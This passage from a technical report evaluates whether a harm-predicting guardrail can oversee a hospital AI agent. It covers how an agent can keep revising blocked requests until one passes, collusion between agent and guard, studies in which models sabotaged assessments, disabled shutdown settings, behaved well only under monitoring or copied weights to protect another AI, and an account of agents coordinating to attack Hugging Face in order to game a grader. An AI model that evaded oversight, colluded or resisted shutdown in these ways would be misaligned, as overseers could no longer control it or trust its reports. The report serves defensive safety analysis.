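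The theorem rules out certainty of an honest system, but honest systems could still be the usual result. It covers training that does not favour one equally capable system over another, whereas the Scientist AI argument relies on a preference for the simpler of two explanations. If training enforces that preference and the honest reading is the simpler one, the design may do better than the theorem suggests. The explicit statements alone do not achieve this, because they are behaviour too.

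Another option is to look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, studied language models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging evidence that a model can retain knowledge that its answers do not reflect. But the researchers had built in the errors and knew the right answers, whereas nobody has a known correct answer for the harm from a new action.

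Even a perfect direct translator would not remove the other sources of error. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which a plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable predictor designs, the translator would still answer "yes" no matter where the diamond was.

### When the agent is more capable than the predictor

All of these errors matter more if the agent understands the consequences of its proposals better than the predictor does. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how such a gap affects oversight by having language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and an overseer tries to prevent this. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting. In Debate, a judge decides between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor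 Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

Their measure of general capability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Elo ratings come from chess. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about 91 percent of the time. The researchers also gave each model separate ratings for overseeing (E_G) and for defeating oversight (E_H) in each game. The overseer's chance of winning is

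p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A less capable overseer can therefore still win if the game favours its role. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating general capability to performance in each role and calculated the chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points in general capability:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
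| Mafia | 13.5% | Both roles improved, the overseer faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | The judge improved, the debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both roles improved, the attacker faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The monitor improved, the escaping AI hardly did |

The result for Debate is no better than it looks, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. The researchers calculated all four percentages from the fitted lines and did not measure them. The calculation allows oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80 percent chance each would all succeed only 51 percent of the time. The researchers used the best number of steps, which may be one, so under the same assumptions a guard that checked the most capable model directly would do no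 better than the table shows.

These figures do not give the error rate of a Scientist AI guardrail. The overseers were general-purpose language models following instructions, with no special training to estimate harm, and their opponents were only role-playing. The differences between the games are more informative. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their hidden functions worked, and the functions that worked were no harder to detect. So a gap in general capability can be a poor guide to the gap in the ability that matters. The hospital should test how well its predictor estimates harm on proposals from the agent it will guard, and repeat the test whenever the vendor upgrades the agent, since an upgrade may leave the predictor too weak to guard it.

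### Why use the agent at all?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter outside a model cannot reliably catch everything harmful. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often a particular guardrail would fail.

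Ball and colleagues also pose a dilemma that does not depend on cryptography. If the guard is much less capable than the agent, it will miss harmful actions. If it is as capable, as Bengio and colleagues require, it could do the work itself, without the untrusted agent, and would probably cost about as much to run. They add that someone would also have to make sure that such a powerful guard is aligned.

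One reply is that judging an action may need different abilities from proposing one. Finding a timetable that gives 300 nurses enough rest is hard, but checking a finished timetable is easy, so a predictor that plans poorly could still do the check well. This reply works when the harm is visible in the proposal, as when a timetable breaks a rule. It is much weaker for the pump restart, because the predictor has to foresee what will happen on the children's ward, and a careful planner would need the same foresight. The results of Engels and colleagues support the idea that the two abilities can grow at different rates, but in Backdoor Code the attacker's ability grew faster.

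Running the guard can add little to the cost of running the agent. Suppose the agent considers 500 possible changes for every one it submits. If the guard used ten times as much computation on the submitted change as the agent used on each candidate, it would add only 2 percent to the total. The hospital's vendor would still have to pay to develop a second highly capable model. It could save much of that money by building the guard from the agent's base model, but the two systems' errors would then be more correlated.

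Someone could also accept the objection and do without the agent. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold could search databases or run simulations instead, and the predictor would assess the results. This would remove the untrusted agent, but the hospital would then face a different problem, the safety of agents built this way, which the 2026 paper does not cover and nobody has yet analysed to the same standard as the known one.

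Ball and colleagues also argue that judging harm can require agency, because sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out. A hospital can often deal with this by trying a change in one clinic under supervision. If the possible harm is irreversible, a trial doesn't solve the problem, and the guardrail should block the action. The hospital then loses the benefit if the action was safe.

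The best reason to have both systems is that they learn in different ways. Developers can train an agent by rewarding it for results, which may teach it skills that are hard to get from a fixed dataset. Consequence-invariant training forbids such rewards for the predictor, so the predictor could know as much as the agent about hospitals and still be worse at running one. If the claim about motive is right, the predictor would also deserve more trust than an equally capable agent, which answers the question of how to align the guard. But an agent that learns by acting also finds out what its actions do. The predictor learns this only if developers train a new version on data that includes the results, so it may know least about the agent's newest methods.

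## Allowing for an agent that searches for approved actions

Harm can get through a guardrail far more often than it did in testing if an agent revises its blocked requests until one passes. A hospital might test its predictor on a few thousand harmful requests from the past and find that the guardrail misses 1 percent of them. That test doesn't account for the agent's search, because nobody chose the past requests for their chances of approval. The agent needs no bad intent to search this way, since one that only wants shorter waiting times will routinely revise a blocked request.

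### How repeated attempts raise the chance of a missed harm

Suppose a harmful plan has many distinct versions, and the guardrail misses each one with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the guardrail approves at least one version of a harmful plan is 9.6 percent for 10 versions, 63 percent for 100 and 99.3 percent for 500. Suppose also that 2 percent of the agent's plans are harmful and that the guardrail always approves the harmless ones. With one attempt per plan, about one approved plan in 5,000 is harmful. With up to 100 versions per plan, about one in 80 is.

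Long plans are not much safer when the agent can search. If a plan needs 50 wrong approvals and the agent makes one attempt at each step, its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. If it can try up to 1,000 versions of each step, the chance is 99.8 percent. This weakens any argument that a large harm is unlikely because many errors would have to coincide.

A real predictor does not make its errors at random, though. It stays the same between training runs, so it either misjudges a given version or it doesn't, and the 1 percent is the share of versions it misjudges. Submitting an identical request again should gain the agent nothing. The one exception is when the predictor averages over statements that the Explainer has sampled, because its estimate may then vary a little between submissions, and a borderline request might pass on the second attempt. The scaffold can prevent this by storing each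 verdict and reusing it.

A fixed predictor also repeats the same errors. If it misjudges 10 of 1,000 versions, an agent that tries 100 at random has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10, and an agent that tries all 1,000 is certain to find one. The errors remain until the developers train a new predictor, and they are present in every other hospital that uses the same one.

Versions of the same plan are usually similar, so the predictor tends to get them all right or many of them wrong. Suppose it catches every version of 98 percent of harmful plans but misses half the versions of the other 2 percent. The average miss rate is still 1 percent, but an agent that tries 100 versions of one plan now has only a 2 percent chance of success, because rewording only helps if the plan is among that 2 percent. But if the agent tries ten versions each of 100 unrelated harmful plans,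 it has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

The hospital can limit the number of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the attempts are independent, so three attempts with a 1 percent chance each have at most a 3 percent chance of success. The scaffold should count attempts by what the requested change would do, however the agent words it, and call a person when the agent reaches the limit. Even without a limit, a search at the guardrail would be easy to notice, because a guardrail that misses 1 percent of harmful requests blocks about 99 for each one it lets through.

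However, a limit on submissions does little if the agent can predict the verdicts. It can then discard most versions itself and submit only the most promising one, whose chance of approval is much higher than 1 percent.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also makes the estimate for the chosen request too favourable. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with errors that average zero for each option, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

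With a guardrail, the agent benefits from the lowest estimate of harm among the versions it tries. Suppose every version of the scheduling change has a true risk of 4.1 percent, and the predictor's errors in log-odds are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate for a single version has a 0.2 percent chance of falling below the 1 percent threshold. With 100 versions, the lowest estimate is typically around 1.2 percent, and the chance that at least one version passes is 18 percent. With 1,000 versions, the lowest estimate is typically around 0.8 percent, and the chance is 86 percent.

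The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule, which pulls extreme estimates back toward the average. Scientist AI's target, the honest posterior P_n, already includes this correction. If P_n gives a request a 1 percent chance of harm on all the evidence, and the prior is sound, that probability stays correct no matter how many other requests the agent compared with this one.

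The curse can return because Q only approximates P_n, and its computational errors act like the random errors in the example. It can also return because the agent may know something that the predictor doesn't, which makes the agent's choice evidence. If an agent that gains from cancelled appointments picked this change out of 500, the predictor should take that into account. The scaffold can help by including in the context how many versions the agent considered and which ones the guardrail blocked.

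### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several forms of it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

The regressional form is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value X and an independent error Z that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. The expected true value of an option with a given score is then

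E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the true value does, only half of any apparent improvement is real. Choosing a higher score still helps, because the true value rises with the score. This is less reassuring for a guardrail, because the agent looks for the request that best serves its goal among those that pass, rather than the safest one.

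In the extremal form, selection leads to cases where the score and the true value are no longer correlated. Suppose that in the hospital's records, staff sometimes moved blood tests a day or two earlier, and this always caught problems sooner. The predictor has learned that earlier tests are safer. The agent now proposes moving all tests six weeks earlier, before the drug could have caused any damage that the tests would detect. The predictor might rate this as safer than any change in the records.

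*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which selection first helps and then hurts. A model gives one of three answers, and a flawed score combines how acceptable the answer is with an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
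| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Without selection, the average acceptability is 0.743. Choosing the highest-scoring of five answers raises it to about 0.84, because A usually scores highest and C seldom appears. With 100 answers, C almost always appears and scores highest, and the average falls to about 0.47. In a test with five answers, the score would have seemed to work well.

### Measurements of overoptimization

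Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. They worked with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then selected answers using a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the output from what the model would normally write, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

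KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the possible answers by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1) at position u. Averaging ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density gives the formula, provided that no answers tie. KL grows slowly with n, from about 1.4 for n = 10 to about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

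With d = √KL, the gold score relative to the starting model fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning here means training the model to earn high proxy scores. α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. The researchers found the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score began to fall. Proxies trained on more data also did better.

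Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which a model actively manipulates the score, because the GPT-3 series models they used were not capable enough to do this. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL. They proved this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. A curve in √(ln M) fitted the best gold scores very well. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted about as well, but growth is slow under either curve.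 If the square-root form is right, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

The result also implies that K should grow no faster than ln M, so the number of candidates an agent can safely search grows at most roughly in proportion to the data. This is only a rough guide for guardrails, because neither study measured how often a harmful action falls below a threshold. But it suggests that a hospital cannot collect data fast enough to keep up with an agent that searches a thousand times as many candidates.

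*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes in the world tends to cause a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Limiting the agent's search may therefore be worthwhile even when the predictor is good.

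### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

How much an agent can gain from searching depends on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare if errors are normally distributed, but if errors are heavy-tailed, they are uncommon yet still frequent enough for a search to find.

Take the 1 percent threshold again, and errors in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation:

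| True probability of harm | Chance of approval, normal errors | Chance of approval, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 130 |
| 50% | 2 in 10^20 | 1 in 3,700 |

If the predictor's errors are normally distributed, no realistic search would find an approved version of an action that has a 50 percent chance of causing serious harm. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an agent that tried 4,000 independent versions would have about a 66 percent chance of finding one. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the difference, because the two distributions have the same standard deviation and the large errors would rarely appear in a sample of a few hundred.

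*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for reward models. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily good. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards but are no more useful than the original model, so even a strict KL limit may not help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that strong selection can even make the outcome worse when the error has a heavier tail than the true value.

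Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in actual reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. This is encouraging, but they warn that later reward models could differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. A harm predictor might have heavy tails if it is usually accurate but fails completely when it lacks one crucial fact, such as the pump fault in the previous section.

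### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Programs that play the board game Go better than any human can still have weaknesses that an opponent can find by searching. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by leading it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

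KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and found that a newly trained attacker won 65 percent of its games against a defended version from December 2023, which examined 4,096 positions before each move. After the developer added more training positions, another new attacker won 56 percent against the version from May 2024, even though that version examined 65,536 positions per move. The defences reduced the win rate and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But neither they nor the extra computation stopped new attackers from winning more than half their games, so giving the predictor more time on difficult requests may not be enough to prevent evasion.

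A harm predictor has some advantages over a Go program. KataGo has to make a move even in a position it cannot evaluate reliably, whereas the predictor can return a high estimate and the hospital can keep its old schedule. The attackers also trained against KataGo itself, and the hospital does not have to let an agent train against its predictor. But the attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs, so an agent might find a gap by practising on a different predictor. The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not rule out large gaps, though they do not show how often a harm predictor would fail.

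### What the accuracy result covers

The accuracy result of Bengio and colleagues assumes that Q converges to P_n on the queries that come up in deployment. When the predictor guards an agent, the agent is part of the process that selects those queries.

If the distribution of queries describes ordinary requests and stays fixed, the result does not cover an agent that looks for errors. Suppose that after t weeks of training the predictor is wrong about one in every 1,000 × t requests. The share of errors goes to zero, but an agent that finds one of the remaining errors can submit that request every time. If the distribution instead includes the agent's choices, the result does cover them, but only by assuming that the predictor will be accurate on the requests the agent picks, which is what the hospital wanted to find out.

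A weaker guarantee is possible if the agent's requests cannot differ too much from ordinary ones. Suppose the agent is at most w times as likely as an ordinary user to submit any given request. Its share of errors is then at most w times the ordinary share. If one ordinary request in 10,000 is an error and w is 50, at most 0.5 percent of the agent's requests are errors. If the agent chooses among n ordinary requests, w is at most n. If it invents requests nobody else would make, there may be no such limit.

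Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. An agent looking for new ways to shorten waiting times will keep producing untested conditions.

Although the paper leaves adversarial queries out of scope, it gives reasons to expect partial robustness to them. The main one is contextualization, which would lead the predictor to treat an agent's statement that the pharmacists have checked the change as a claim that may be false. The predictor would also treat an instruction in the request as a record that someone wrote it, and would have no reason to obey it. Contextualization also gives some protection against false records in the training data, though Bengio and colleagues note that it does not rule out attacks that systematically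 affect that data or the system that labels it.

This defence works well against requests that rely on false claims, but much less well against selection, because a selected request can be completely accurate. In the earlier example of the 60 drug warnings, the predictor had all the rules and still missed the harm.

A better reason for optimism is that an honest predictor should be uncertain about unusual requests. If plausible theories differ on whether bringing blood tests forward by six weeks would cause harm, the average should include the ones that predict harm, and the guardrail should block the change. This works when those theories have enough weight and Q reproduces the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues say the network's direct answers may be "brittle out of distribution", meaning unreliable on cases unlike its training data. They expect the Explainer to help but have not tested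 it on requests that an agent selected.

Under the conditions described earlier, the bound for the pessimistic guardrail covers all actions at once, so the agent does not make the bound more likely to fail by trying more versions of an action. But a neural network could only approximate the probabilities in that bound, which would reintroduce errors that the agent could find.

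## Deciding what would count as collusion, and what it requires

Limiting the number of attempts does little to prevent collusion. An agent that has to search for the predictor's mistakes will have requests blocked along the way, but a predictor that favours the agent's plan would approve it the first time. The assessor therefore has to ask what could lead a predictor to favour the plan.

Collusion requires the predictor to have a goal or policy that serves the agent's plan, so neither a run of low estimates nor general leniency is enough. A predictor that halves every estimate helps the agent, but it helps everyone else just as much. The hospital can also find the fault by comparing past estimates with what happened to patients.

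### Four conditions to check

People who collude usually have a reason to, know whom they are dealing with, agree on what to do, and have some way to stop each other from backing out. An agent and a predictor could collude without meeting all of these conditions.

| Condition | Is it necessary? | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A motive: a shared interest, or a payment the predictor values | Always | How developers trained and selected the predictor |
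| Recognition of the partner or the plan | One of the two, unless the predictor lowers all its estimates | Whether estimates change with the apparent source or purpose of a request |
| A common plan | No agreement is necessary, but one helps if the harm takes many steps | What each system can learn about the other's behaviour |
| A reason not to defect | Only if one side could gain by letting the other down | Whether the two deal with each other repeatedly and remember it |

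"Motive" has a broad meaning here. The predictor might favour the same outcome as the agent, or favour whoever gives it something. A learned habit of approving certain plans would also count, even if nothing inside the predictor resembles a wish.

The predictor does not have to recognise the agent if it favours any change of a certain type, such as one that weakens human oversight. A shared base model might help the two systems recognise each other. They also do not have to discuss a plan, since the agent can do all the planning while the predictor follows a simple rule.

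Defection matters mainly when the predictor colludes in exchange for a reward. If the agent offers a reward for a low estimate, it has no reason to deliver it once it has the approval, and a predictor with no memory between queries cannot hold it to the offer. If both systems favour the same outcome, they can collude without a promise. Removing the predictor's memory therefore makes bribery harder but does much less to prevent collusion based on a shared goal.

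### Paying the supervisor to hide what it knows

The standard model of a bribed supervisor comes from economics. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) describes a principal who hires an agent to do work and a supervisor to report on it. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. The supervisor, an engineer, tests a sample, learns how many are faulty, and reports a number that may be false.

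If the principal can see every payment, he can pay the engineer a fixed salary and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying. This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because the engineer then reports few faults and the two share the gain. In this example, the engineer becomes useless to the principal, whatever the principal pays him. Tirole notes that the principal can do better if he also observes some result that depends on quality, because he can tie the engineer's pay to it.

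Another solution is to outbid the worker, provided that the engineer can prove a fault when he finds one. Suppose the worker loses $1,000 if the engineer reports a faulty batch. The worker would then pay up to $1,000 to keep the engineer quiet. Secret payments are awkward and often take the form of favours, so suppose the engineer values each dollar the worker spends at only 80 cents. The best possible bribe is worth $800 to him, and a bonus of slightly more than $800 for each proven fault makes honesty more profitable. Economists call such a reward collusion-proof. With s for the worker's stake and k for the share of a bribe's cost that reaches the engineer as value, the condition is

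bonus ≥ k × s

If 5 percent of batches are faulty, the bonus costs the principal about $40 per batch. Halving the worker's penalty would halve the bonus but give the worker less reason to be careful. The bonus would also reward the engineer for inventing faults, if he could do so.

### A supervisor that values no payment

If the predictor places no value on payment, k is zero, and the hospital does not need a bonus however much the agent stands to gain. This is a large advantage over a human inspector, whose bonus has to rise with the stakes.

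A bonus for each action the predictor blocked would give it a stake in its verdicts, which consequence-invariant training rules out. The bonus would also train the predictor to overestimate harm.

To resist bribery, the predictor would have to lack both a stake in its report and any use for a bribe. Tirole's engineer on a fixed salary is a poor comparison because, although he has no stake in his report, he still wants money, so even a small bribe can change what he writes. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove both the stake and the use for a bribe, but whether it succeeds is a separate question.

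Setting k to zero also addresses only bribery, and a supervisor who shares the agent's aim will protect the agent without a bribe. Tirole draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers. Tirole's theory also implies that long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce. He uses this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why states keep independent civil servants who move between posts. A predictor that starts each query without memories has some of the same protection against collusion.

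A supervisor can also collude by not monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The scaffold sends every request to the predictor, so the predictor cannot skip one. But the Explainer, which proposes the statements the predictor considers, could leave out the one that reveals the harm. The estimate would then follow correctly from an incomplete set of statements, so an assessor should examine those statements as well as the final number.

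### Pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement

The best-studied cases of machines acting like colluders come from price-setting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each choice will earn in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Without being told to collude, the programs eventually learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, and this punishment gradually faded.

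Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026) tested whether language models have the same tendency without these drawbacks. Two firms each used a separate copy of GPT-4 to set a price in each of 300 successive periods. Each copy was given both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The copies could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

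The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that profit was important, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Each item cost 1 unit to make. In this market, two firms that competed only once would each charge about 1.47 and earn about 22.3 per period, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn about 33.7 from each. With the prompt that mentioned lower prices, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, a little over halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The prompt that stressed profit led to total profits close to the monopoly level.

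A repeat in February 2026 using a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the profit-focused prompt gave an average price of 1.79. Telling GPT-4 to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make future punishment a weaker deterrent, made almost no difference. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behavior in a market where firms choose quantities of several goods. The models divided the goods between them.

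High prices alone do not prove that the models had a strategy. With the profit-focused prompt, some prices were above the monopoly level, which benefits neither firm. To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the model's prices by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup on average. Concern about price wars therefore seems to have contributed, but the effect is too small to explain most of the increase. The researchers also acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one time horizon.

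One result suggests that the reason not to defect can be quite weak. When the two firms used different prompts, the firm whose prompt mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more than its competitor. Prices still stayed above the competitive level.

The experiments show that blocking messages between the agent and the predictor is not enough to rule out collusion. But they are weak evidence about a predictor without a motive, because developers rewarded the Q-learning programs for profit and the researchers told the language models to pursue it. Each firm also gained directly when the other kept its price high, whereas a predictor trained only for accuracy gets no reward when the agent succeeds. The effect of the prompts points to a risk in LawZero's short-term plan, in which the predictor is an adapted language model. If that model still responds to instructions, a scaffold prompt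 to "help the hospital run efficiently" could give it a goal that its training did not.

### Peer preservation

Models can also favour another AI when nobody has told them to. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models office tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown or deletion. In one task, the model graded a year of financial results that another AI was responsible for. The results showed steady losses, so company guidelines required the lowest grade, which meant shutting that AI down. Other tasks involved scoring the other AI's answers or managing the server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

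To vary the relationship between the two AIs, the researchers used a file or memory summary that described the other AI as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other AI (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

All eight models broke rules to protect another AI in at least some cases. They introduced errors into assessments, switched off shutdown settings, complied only when they expected monitoring, or copied the other AI's weights elsewhere. They did this even for uncooperative AIs, but more often for cooperative ones, with a maximum rate of 99 percent.

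*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, possibly because the model had changed.

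The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which counts against the idea that AIs have a special loyalty to each other. The cause is still unclear. According to *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026), the models may have learned human loyalty from their training text, or their safety training may have taught them to treat deleting a useful AI as harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also suggest imitation of human drives as a possible cause. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that people easily misread staged tests like this, which deliberately put models in conflicts that may be rare in ordinary use.

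A guard can be dangerous without any special loyalty to AIs, though. Suppose the hospital's predictor learns that one more high estimate will lead the hospital to shut down the agent. If the predictor has a policy of protecting whoever its estimates threaten, it may return 0.2 percent instead of 4.1 percent. This could happen even if the agent offered nothing and didn't know about the policy. The low estimate would count as collusion if it let a harmful plan through, because protecting the agent would also serve the agent's plan.

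The scaffold can make collusion less likely by giving the predictor only information that bears on harm. The predictor needs a record of the agent's earlier changes, because their risks can add up, but it does not need a trust score or a description of what will happen to the agent. This protection is limited, because a capable predictor may still infer what will happen to the agent.

The eight models were general-purpose, whereas Scientist AI's training is meant to remove both suspected causes. Contextualization is meant to make the predictor explain human loyalty rather than imitate it, and the predictor gets no reward for preventing harm. A predictor adapted from an existing language model, however, might keep tendencies from its earlier training. In the replication, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, misbehaved at about the same overall rate after each of three training stages, although the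 kind of misbehaviour changed. This is only one model, and its developers did not use LawZero's training method. Still, an assessor should not assume that further training has removed a tendency because one form of it has become rarer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents coordinated on a much larger scale, and outside a staged test of loyalty, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills, and they were supposed to work separately. Lu and Bengio summarise later investigations by OpenAI and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unofficial message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They divided up tasks and asked each other for help, and some risked failing their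 own tests to collect information for the group.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. They had found a shortcut to the correct answers and believed the grader would reject answers obtained that way, but it only checked whether an answer was correct. The grader did not cooperate with them, so in the terms used here the attack was closer to attempted evasion than to collusion.

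The incident is strong evidence that agents can develop a common plan even when their developers intend them to work alone. A hospital with several agents should expect them to share what they learn about the guardrail, and should not rely on the agent being unable to organise collusion. But all the participants were agents with similar tests to pass, so the incident does not show that a predictor trained only for accuracy would join them. The predictor's lack of motive matters more as a result, because the agents may be able to supply the other conditions for collusion.

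### Drexler's argument for diverse systems

If nobody can be sure that one predictor lacks a motive, the hospital could use several. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can avoid collusion even among very capable AI systems. They can build systems that differ in training, knowledge and tasks, and have some check the work of others. A deception that needs every checker to take part is fragile because one honest report can expose it.

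The argument holds even if the systems have goals, as long as their goals and policies differ so much that they are unlikely to favour the same harmful plan. Suppose the hospital uses three predictors and blocks an action if any of them gives a high estimate. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of favouring the agent's plan, the chance that all three do is 1 in 1,000.

The main objection is that the chances may not be independent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that something the predictors share, such as pretraining text, makes them all favour the plan, the total rises to about 2.1 percent. Adding a hundred more predictors with the same background would not bring it below 2 percent. Giving the predictors different tasks may not help much either if systems with different goals would all benefit from weaker human oversight.

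The pricing results support this objection only in part. Different prompts did not bring prices down to the competitive level, but both firms used GPT-4 and both pursued profit, so they were much less diverse than Drexler recommends. The Hugging Face agents also had similar tasks and could share what they knew, so neither case tests the arrangement he proposes.

The hospital also has to act on a lone warning. If it averages the three estimates, two low ones can hide a high one. If it blocks on any high estimate, it will stop more safe actions. Three predictors that each wrongly block 3 percent of safe actions could together block up to 9 percent. Giving the predictors different information makes it harder for them to coordinate, but it may leave only one of them with the facts that reveal the harm. If that predictor favours the agent's plan, the honest predictors will approve the action too.

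Drexler's argument is still useful to someone who doubts that training can produce a predictor without goals, because the protection it describes does not require one. Under the same argument, a goal-free predictor could work alongside other guards, as the one least likely to join them in favouring a harmful plan.

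## Testing the claim that a goal-free predictor has no motive

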